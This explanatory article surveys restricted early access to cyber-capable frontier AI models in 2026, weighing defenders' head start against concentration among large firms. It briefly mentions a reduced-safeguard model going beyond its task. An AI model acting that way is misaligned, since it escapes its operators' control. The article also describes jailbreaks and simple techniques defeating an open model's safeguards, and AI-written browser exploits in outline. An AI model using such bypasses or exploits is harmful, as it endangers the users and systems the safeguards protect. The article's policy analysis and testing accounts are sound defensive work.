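# Early access to restricted frontier AI models: critical infrastructure, large companies and the risk of concentration

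## What restricted early access means

Restricted early access means that an AI developer lets only approved organisations use a model, either before a public release or in place of one. Some of these organisations get the same model sooner, and others get a version with fewer safeguards. Under general availability, by contrast, any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model.

The practice became prominent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that a group of large technology and security firms, a bank and roughly 40 other organisations would use it for defensive work instead. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose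 AI models available at the time. OpenAI and Google now run comparable programmes.

Access to the newest models is restricted because they are very good at finding faults in software, which attackers can use to steal data or shut systems down. Differential access is the policy of giving defenders more capability than others, or giving it to them sooner. It aims to give defenders a head start, which is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' use of a comparable one. The concern is that the policy could also cause entrenchment, a lasting competitive advantage that established firms get from the access rules rather than from better products.

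### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that repairs it. A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) follows one flaw from discovery to repair. OpenAI's researchers used a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 speeds up that code by compiling it and leaving out checks that look unnecessary. In one place the compiler wrongly skipped a check while converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then uses that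 number as a position in an array (a numbered row of slots in memory), the compiler may treat the position as valid and omit the check that would have caught the error. An attacker's web page can then read or overwrite memory outside the array, and perhaps run the attacker's own code. V8 also isolates its working memory from the rest of the program, and getting past that isolation generally takes a second flaw, which the model also found.

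Up to this point, the work would be just as useful to a criminal, who would have kept the flaw secret and built the web page. The researchers instead checked the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-15903).

A flaw remains a risk after a fix is published, because attackers can use the patch to work out where the flaw is. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This result covers one flaw and comes from the developer's own test. Still, few organisations test and install an update in half an hour, and many take weeks.

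Cyber skills are dual-use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers, and developers cannot easily separate the two uses. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the cyber skill of Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, removing the skill would probably also make the model worse at programming. Defenders need attack skills too. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, gives the example of researchers who try to break into a server to learn what an intruder could do with a flaw.

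### Safeguards and refusals

Developers therefore leave the skill in the model and try to control its use in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests. They also add safeguards around it, chiefly classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the traffic and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. Both methods block legitimate security work as well as malicious requests.

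OpenAI sells approved defenders access to less restricted models through its Daybreak programme. The programme has two verification tiers, which are levels of access with their own eligibility rules, permitted uses and security requirements. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards around the model. Daybreak Red also provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, a setting known as reduced refusals.

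OpenAI measured the difference by counting how often each version completed requests about advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary form and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. So nearly all the resistance to the most aggressive requests comes from the model's training, and lifting the outer screen, as Blue does, changes almost nothing. Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work, such as code review and malware analysis, which the screen can block by mistake.

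The test is OpenAI's own, and a high completion rate does not necessarily show skill. On another OpenAI evaluation, which rewards finding severe flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than plain GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes this is because the specialised model sometimes writes shorter reports.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June at the same price, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone with the classifiers on, and Mythos 5 to a small group with some of the classifiers off.

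When Fable's classifiers link a request to cyberattacks, to biology and chemistry, or to copying the model's abilities into a rival system, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos. The safeguards can also be removed separately. Security partners get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biological safeguards but with the cyber ones.

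For nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, an organisation off the list could not use an Anthropic model of this class for anything, including security, accounting and drug research. Since then it has lacked only the functions that the classifiers restrict. That is still a large gap for a company that competes in security products, but it may hardly matter to a retailer.

The protection this arrangement provides depends on the classifiers. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later the company called Fable's safeguards robust enough, which fits poorly with the earlier statement. In Anthropic's tests the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade them. A separate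 bug bounty invited such attempts, and more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally.

Anthropic has continued the pairing. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September versions as one model with different levels of safeguards, and Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports the same of the 5.2 versions. OpenAI, by contrast, made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, so approved users receive a different model, not just the same model with weaker safeguards.

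### Three kinds of early access

Press coverage often uses "early access" for arrangements with quite different purposes.

A commercial preview lets favoured customers try a product shortly before launch, and gives the developer feedback and testimonials. Before Fable 5 was released, Stripe, a payments company, ran it on a codebase of 50 million lines and reported that it finished in a day a migration that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe's advantage was brief because anyone could buy the same model from 9 June.

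Restricted access for defence is limited to a permitted purpose and might never widen to the public. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, participants scan their own software and open-source code for flaws and run simulated attacks on their own systems. There was no standard price at which companies outside the programme could buy access.

Government testing before release has a different aim, which is to learn what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute had a brief initial period to test Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in that time. Such testing produces findings but does not give the testers the right to use the model to defend, for example, a ministry's network. In the United States, two terms that recur in this debate come from Executive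 Order 14409. A "covered frontier model" is one that the government designates because of its advanced cyber capabilities, and a "trusted partner" is an organisation approved to use a model early. The order does not list who qualifies.

The first two kinds overlap in practice. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, after which participants would pay for Mythos Preview like any customer. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to what it called "trusted customer partners" before launch and published a testimonial from one of them, the security firm SpecterOps. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to grow its business sales. Some firms can also sell what they build with access granted for defense. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* notes that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build OpenAI's models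 into security products and services.

### The main releases of 2026

The table lists each model's first users, who are often a smaller group than its later users. It also leaves out some releases. Shao counts GPT-6 Cyber as OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, after versions in April, June and August.

| Date (2026) | Model | First permitted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners and about 40 other organisations |
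| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General availability |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Existing users of Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | A limited group; general availability on 9 July |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: general availability. Mythos: trusted-access programmes |
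| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A select group of Daybreak Red customers |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: general availability. Mythos: verified organisations, and Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying users, the same day |
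| 2 December | GPT-6.2 Cyber (announcement) | Eligible customers, to whom OpenAI promised early access |

OpenAI limited the May preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). A source cited in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) put the model roughly level with Mythos. The full version followed on 22 June, with OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was available only to a limited group for thirteen days, during a period of US government restrictions on access.

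GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated it "Critical", the top level of the company's own risk scale, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. General models released the same month were far more widely available. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 among the public releases, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) says both GPT-6.2 models were open to ChatGPT subscribers on the day of launch.

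The December entry marks an announcement. In a post of 2 December, which ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI promised that eligible customers "will get early access" to GPT-6.2 Cyber through its own services and through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models. In its account of the Amazon partnership, OpenAI described the model as "coming soon" to Bedrock, where eligible customers could already use the older GPT-6 Cyber. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI und AWS* adds that OpenAI gave no date.

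### Who runs critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Organizations differ on what it includes. According to Hardwareluxx, Amazon's list of essential services includes health care, finance, transport, water and energy. Anthropic also named communications and hardware when it extended Glasswing in June.

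An operator is the organisation that runs such a service. Some operators are large listed companies. JPMorgan Chase, for example, moves payments on a national scale, and its security team already uses OpenAI's cyber models to simulate attacks. Others are public bodies, such as a city hospital or a transport authority. Many are small, like a town's water department or a rural electricity cooperative, and may have no full-time security staff. Nearly all operators depend on vendors, the companies and nonprofits that write their software.

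The Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue, is a rough proxy for incumbents, companies that already hold a strong position in their markets. It overlaps only partly with critical infrastructure. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft are on the list and would also count as critical infrastructure or its suppliers under any sensible definition. A clothing chain can also be on the list, although its failure would not threaten anyone's water or power. The list excludes municipal waterworks because they are not companies. It also excludes the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit among Glasswing's launch partners that supports the kernel inside most of the world's servers, and all foreign operators.

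Size still matters indirectly. Anthropic estimates that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure reflects how widely software is used, and a utility with 20,000 customers cannot come close to it, though a failure there would be just as serious for those customers. Under this approach, the small utility benefits through its suppliers. A vendor with access to the model finds the flaw and writes the patch, and the utility has to install it without using the model itself.

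## Why defenders are given access first

Differential access gives defenders a head start, which is meant to make up for the extra time they need to act on a flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it the same day, while a defender has to confirm it, write a patch, test it and install it on every machine that runs the software. If both sides received a powerful model at the same time, the attackers would benefit sooner.

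The argument also assumes that nobody can keep the capability scarce for long. Rivals build similar models, and some publish them as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The publisher can't recall an open-weight model, see what people do with it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Withholding a model from everyone might be safer if it kept the capability scarce for good, but it only delays the problem and leaves defenders with nothing to prepare with in the meantime. In August OpenAI described its answer as reaching "trusted defenders everywhere before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale."

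A developer can't vet every defender at once, so it starts with organisations whose repairs protect many others. A fix to an operating system, for example, helps everyone who installs it, many more than a fix to one retailer's stock database would help.

### Matching access to the model and the defender

The June 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* developed this idea ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It describes three approaches, ranging from open to closed as the model's cyber skills grow.

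Promote Access is for models that carry little risk. The developer releases the model widely, perhaps with its weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through trials, subsidies or partnerships with security firms, because many defenders lack the staff to take up a new tool without help. The paper also recommends this approach for a stronger model once open-weight models match it.

Manage Access sorts users into tiers. In the paper's example, operating-system makers and large security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Startups, independent researchers and smaller firms that secure infrastructure get a version that will write a test exploit for a flaw but won't plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. Tiering takes a good deal of administration, and badly drawn tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

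Deny by Default is for models that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or that find and exploit flaws faster than the present system of private disclosure can handle. Only a few selected defenders can use such a model. The approach still gives them an advantage over attackers, because complete denial would create what the paper calls an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become steadily more exposed to any adversary that obtains a similar model. In the strictest version, no outside organisation has access to the model. Instead, a government or developer uses it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' behalf and gives them the results.

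To choose among the approaches, a developer scores the model's cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). The developer scores each type of skill separately and uses the highest score. This score is a proxy for risk, since real harm also depends on things that are hard to forecast, such as how cheaply attackers could use the model.

The paper then weighs two qualities of each defender. Maturity covers how well the defender protects itself and whether it has the people to use the model. Criticality is how much the digital world, or an essential service, depends on the defender. As models become more capable, developers should generally require more maturity.

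Microsoft is highly capable and many people depend on it, so it gets access first. An independent bug hunter is also capable, but few people depend on that person directly, so bug hunters get access later and would be among the first to lose it after a jump in AI capability. Power companies are harder to place because millions of people may depend on one, yet it may run decades-old control equipment and employ nobody who knows AI. The paper recommends giving these companies extra support and also working through their suppliers, such as equipment makers and the firms that monitor many utilities' networks.

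These criteria favour large firms. Market share counts towards criticality, and large firms usually have bigger security teams, which count towards maturity. A developer could apply the criteria in good faith and still end up with a list of incumbents.

The 2026 programmes fit the scheme fairly well. Project Glasswing in April was close to Deny by Default. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers resemble Manage Access, with the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as the bottom tier.

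### When a head start is long enough

A head start protects a system only if the repair reaches it before attackers catch up:

time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it < head start

The second term includes confirming the flaw and reporting it to the software's maintainers. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck because Mythos-class models find so many flaws.

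In a hypothetical example with invented figures, defenders have a six-month head start and two organisations run the same faulty software. One installs updates quickly and the other slowly.

| Stage | Fast installer | Slow installer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 1 month | 1 month |
| Write the patch | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Install the patch | 2 months | 7 months |
| Total | 3.5 months | 8.5 months |
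| Result with a 6-month head start | Safe with 2.5 months to spare | Exposed for 2.5 months |

A six-month head start leaves at most four and a half months to install a patch, and some utilities take longer than that to change a control system. A defender that needs seven months for installation would still not finish within the head start, even if a better model found the flaw and wrote the patch instantly.

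The head start is also shorter for defenders who join late. One admitted two months in has four months left, so the fast installer would finish only two weeks before the head start ends. Anthropic announced its second group of Glasswing partners eight weeks after the first. *Asymmetry by Design* suggested a standard 90-day window in which major software makers could search their own products with a new model. With the figures above, even the fast installer would miss that deadline by two weeks.

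The inequality is a simplification. It treats protection as all or nothing, but every system patched in time is a gain, even if others miss the deadline. It also leaves out the information that a published patch gives attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit that information. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and compromised six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it produced a web page that could read the files of anyone who loaded it.

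Once attackers have a model like that, defenders will have much less time to install each new patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. So defenders need to install as many patches as they can before attackers get one.

### How quickly others have caught up

On 2 June, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Two days later, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), thought open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders.

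AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking web applications, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

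The study therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a separate evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports the lower figure because it also found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

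But Opus 4.6 came out before April, when AISI recorded some of its largest ever gains with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those gains.

Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and that selected security partners would have access in the meantime (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then published the weights. Anthropic's researchers tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

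In 410 attempts to build complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic ran the test and has a commercial interest in how dangerous an open rival looks, but the result suggests that the head start that began on 7 April lasted a little under five months for this kind of work.

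Broader measures show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the level that leading closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of cyber skill from the research organisation Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 also finds long attacks harder. When the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

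Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, so one company arriving early doesn't refute it. But planning around the forecast's lower end would have been a mistake. With a head start of just under five months, the fast installer in the example has only about five weeks to spare, and the slow one stays exposed for nearly four months.

Frontier models have since improved again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December result on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, and the median run with the newer model cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting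 position than AISI intended. Even so, the gap between Sol and its successors is large. Each advance of this kind gives those with access a new head start, and the length of April's head start is weak evidence of how long the next will last.

### Why developers limit the number of participants

Every participant gives attackers another way to reach the model. A criminal could steal a login, bribe an employee or break into a company that has access. Suppose each participant has an independent 0.1% chance of causing such a leak during the programme. The chance that *n* participants all avoid one is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 5% with 50 participants, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000.

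The first two group sizes are roughly those of Glasswing in April and June, but the 0.1% is invented, and nobody outside the developers could say whether it is close. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because participants use the same cloud services and login systems, so one break-in could expose several of them. Such shared exposure makes a leak somewhat less likely than the formula gives, but several leaks at once more likely. The risk per participant probably also rises as a programme grows, since the best-protected organisations tend to join first.

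Better security lets a programme grow without adding risk. If the chance per participant fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, a programme could grow from 200 participants to 2,000 and its overall risk would stay at 18%. This is presumably why Anthropic makes new partners meet security requirements before they get access. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and asks for legal attestations, and since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys.

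OpenAI also warns that a model with reduced safeguards may do damage even if nothing is stolen, either because an approved user misuses it or because the model goes beyond its task. The company advises customers to run such models in isolated environments and to specify which systems the models may access.

Extra participants also add less when verification is the bottleneck. Another hundred teams scanning the same open-source library would mostly add to its maintainers' pile of unread reports. Those teams would be much more useful scanning software that nobody has examined, so the case for a small group depends on what the excluded organisations would have worked on.

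The harm from a leak depends on what is stolen and on whether attackers can already download something comparable. When participants use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can close a stolen account, but it could not take back stolen weights. In May, stolen access to Mythos Preview would have given a criminal group capabilities it could not get elsewhere. By September, the group could have got much of the same by downloading GLM-5.3 for free.

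### Do attackers already have what they need?

Restricting the best models achieves little if attackers can find the same bugs without them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Aisle, a security firm that sells its own AI system, claimed at the time to outperform Mythos in several tests.

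Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task, such as finding zero-days. He thinks it would gain more from a private model that helps with many tasks, from breaking into a network to staying there and spreading, and GLM-5.2 was already available for that in June. A commentary in Lawfare went further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should focus on tightening security instead.

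Some later tests support the critics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the security firm A Security had planted in web applications. It beat all five closed models in the comparison and cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered one company's software and one type of target, and the cost figures excluded several parts of a full scan.

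The developers largely concede that the capability will spread. Fasano and colleagues present the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start, during which the participants found more than 10,000 flaws. This argument holds up reasonably well for difficult work. On a set of 100 exploit-writing tasks from Anthropic, GLM-5.2 never gained full control of the target program, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4%. So for most of the summer, the best open model apparently could not do what Mythos Preview could.

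The advantage of restricted models also tends to be clearer in harder attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals, which compared an open DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol under Daybreak access. Overall, GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. When the attack had to pass through one company's network into another's, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. However, an attempt with DeepSeek cost two or three dollars, against $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker on a budget may prefer six attempts with DeepSeek to one with GPT-6 Sol.

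It is still unclear how much harm the head start prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his early-autumn argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people in the field named "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view, though nervously, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive overhaul he expects the software industry to face. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploit harms nobody until a victim visits the attacker's page.

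### The cost to defenders left out

Narrow access keeps the model from people who would use it well. Independent researchers and small security firms find many serious flaws, but a list of large organisations will leave out most of these researchers and firms. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges this drawback and names water utilities, schools and health facilities among the attractive targets that often can't afford even basic security tools.

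Both developers support extending access beyond a small group. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It proposed to widen access in stages, with more Glasswing partners, a separate verification programme for specific defensive tasks, and general release once it had strong enough safeguards. In the meantime it offered Claude Security, a product that scans code with its public models. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations and describes wide access for defenders as crucial despite the risks.

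Those plans answer the objection only to the extent that the developers carry them out. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic thought would need such tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai, by contrast, used temporary restrictions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require lasting registration. Everyone, including attackers, got Z.ai's model after two weeks. In the hypothetical example, two weeks is enough time to write the patch, but not to find the flaw first or install the patch afterwards.

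The excluded defenders can also use GLM-5.3 as a substitute, since they can download it as easily as a criminal can. The reasoning in *Asymmetry by Design* implies that a developer should move towards Promote Access once open models match its own. Restrictions on exploit-writing at the level of Mythos Preview have therefore become hard to justify on security grounds. The argument for restricting a newer model such as GPT-6 Cyber is stronger as long as no open model matches it.

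## How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. The April announcement included no application process or entry criteria for companies. Only open-source maintainers could apply publicly, through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source. Roughly 50 organisations had access in April and Anthropic added about 150 more from June, but it has named very few of them.

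### The launch partners

Eleven outside organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing. Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make devices or chips. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, JPMorgan Chase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation is a nonprofit. Some fit more than one category. Microsoft also makes Windows, for example, and Cisco sells security products as well as network equipment.

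According to Anthropic, many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so their head start was longer than if they had gained access that day.

The Fortune 500 gives a rough measure of how many partners are incumbents. Fortune (2026) ranked companies by revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, and a company needed at least $7.5 billion to make the list. Amazon Web Services and Google are parts of larger companies, so the table gives the ranks of their parent companies.

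| Launch partner | Type | Place on the 2026 Fortune 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud provider | 1 (Amazon) |
| Apple | Device maker | 4 |
| Google | Cloud provider | 5 (Alphabet) |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider | 11 |
| JPMorgan Chase | Bank | 12 |
| Nvidia | Chip maker | 16 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Security vendor | 437 |
| Broadcom | Chip maker | Listed, rank not confirmed |
| Cisco | Device maker | Almost certainly listed |
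| CrowdStrike | Security vendor | Revenue too low |
| Linux Foundation | Nonprofit | Not a company |

Nine of the eleven are in the Fortune 500, though the evidence is better for some than for others. Fortune's own figures cover the top six, including five in *America's Most Powerful Companies* (2026). The entries for Palo Alto Networks and Broadcom come from *The 2026 Fortune 500 List is Out* (2026), an analysis by Someka, which sells spreadsheet templates. Cisco's place is an inference from its rank of 74th in Fortune (2024) and its revenue in a single quarter of late 2025, which Trefis gives as $14.9 billion, about twice what the list requires for a whole year. CrowdStrike falls short, with annual revenue of $4.81 billion according to RTTNews' *CrowdStrike Swings To Q4 Profit As Revenue Jumps*, but it is still large for a security company.

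So the launch group was overwhelmingly made up of incumbents, including some of the largest. The top five in the table had combined revenue of about $2.1 trillion, a tenth of the total for all 500 companies.

But size alone doesn't explain the choice. Amazon, Apple and Alphabet were launch partners, but the other seven of the ten largest US companies, including Walmart, UnitedHealth and Exxon Mobil, were not. The Fortune 500 includes 61 energy companies and 47 health care companies. Anthropic named none of them in April, though it did name Palo Alto Networks, which ranks far below most of them. Palo Alto Networks has more than 80,000 customers in over 150 countries, according to Fortune's *Palo Alto Networks* (2026), so a flaw in its firewalls could expose many other organisations' networks. Most of the launch partners make software that other organisations run or build on.

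### The other members

In April Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", without naming them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* later named one, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and described it as an original partner. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) describes the whole first wave as mainly large technology companies and security firms. But it names only launch partners, so its description may not fit the 40 or so other organisations.

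On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, were joining the project. They covered industries mostly missing from the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors. Anthropic said it had consulted existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before expanding.

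Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. The Financial Times identified some of them. In The Free Press Journal's summary of its report, the new members include:

- Samsung and the chip maker SK Hynix
- the mobile operator SK Telecom
- Okta, which makes login software
- Swift, Euroclear and the Intercontinental Exchange, which run financial infrastructure
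- NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA

9to5Mac also mentions Samsung and NATO, but it relies on the same Financial Times report, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

None of these nine is a power company, a water utility or a hospital. Such organisations may well be among the roughly 140 others, but Anthropic's announcement refers to industries, and a member from the power industry could be either a utility or a company that writes control software for utilities. Capacity's headline uses the phrase "critical infrastructure operators", but Anthropic has not said how many of the new members run an essential service themselves.

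### The criterion of 100 million people

In June Anthropic gave its fullest explanation of how it selects members. It said that a successful attack on the code any partner maintains "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This describes the members and is not an entry requirement. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate or what it counts as being affected. A person who can't open an app for an afternoon and a patient whose operation is cancelled might each count as one affected person. An organisation with 90 million users cannot tell whether it narrowly missed out or was never considered.

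Even as a loose guide, the figure strongly favours two kinds of organisation. The first is the maker of shared software, because one flaw in its code can be present wherever the code runs. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* points out that hospitals, banks, telecoms companies and transport providers rely on open-source software. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that is part of a vast number of other programs and that most people who depend on it have never heard of.

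Very large operators can also reach the figure. A bank such as JPMorgan Chase handles payments for people who aren't its customers, and a failure at Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks, could disrupt transfers in many countries. Even big utilities can rarely reach it. New York City's water system, for example, serves more than 8 million people.

This preference can be sound. Suppose Anthropic has one place left, and could give it either to a hospital or to the company whose patient-records software runs in 5,000 hospitals. The hospital could examine and protect its own systems, while the software company could find flaws in the shared product and send a patch to all 5,000 hospitals. If only two in five installed it in time, 2,000 hospitals would be safer, so a selector with no interest in either organisation's profits would choose the software company.

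But the number of people an attack could affect is only half of the calculation. The other half is how much access improves the chance that a flaw is repaired in time:

benefit of access = people who depend on the software × increase in the chance of a timely repair

Suppose that 100 million people use software from a company with an excellent security team, and that access to Mythos raises the chance of a timely repair by one percentage point. Access would then protect an expected 1 million people. Suppose also that a smaller vendor has 5 million users and almost no security staff, and that access raises its chance by 30 points, protecting an expected 1.5 million. The smaller vendor should get the place, although the larger company would rank higher by Anthropic's published figure. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in practice. Google, for example, has its own frontier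 models and a large security team, so it may have had less to gain from Mythos Preview than many organisations outside the programme.

The smaller vendor might not be able to act on what the model finds, because it would need people to check the reports and write the patches. This is part of the reason *Asymmetry by Design* gives weight to a defender's maturity. If the vendor lacks those people, the example's figure of 30 points is far too high.

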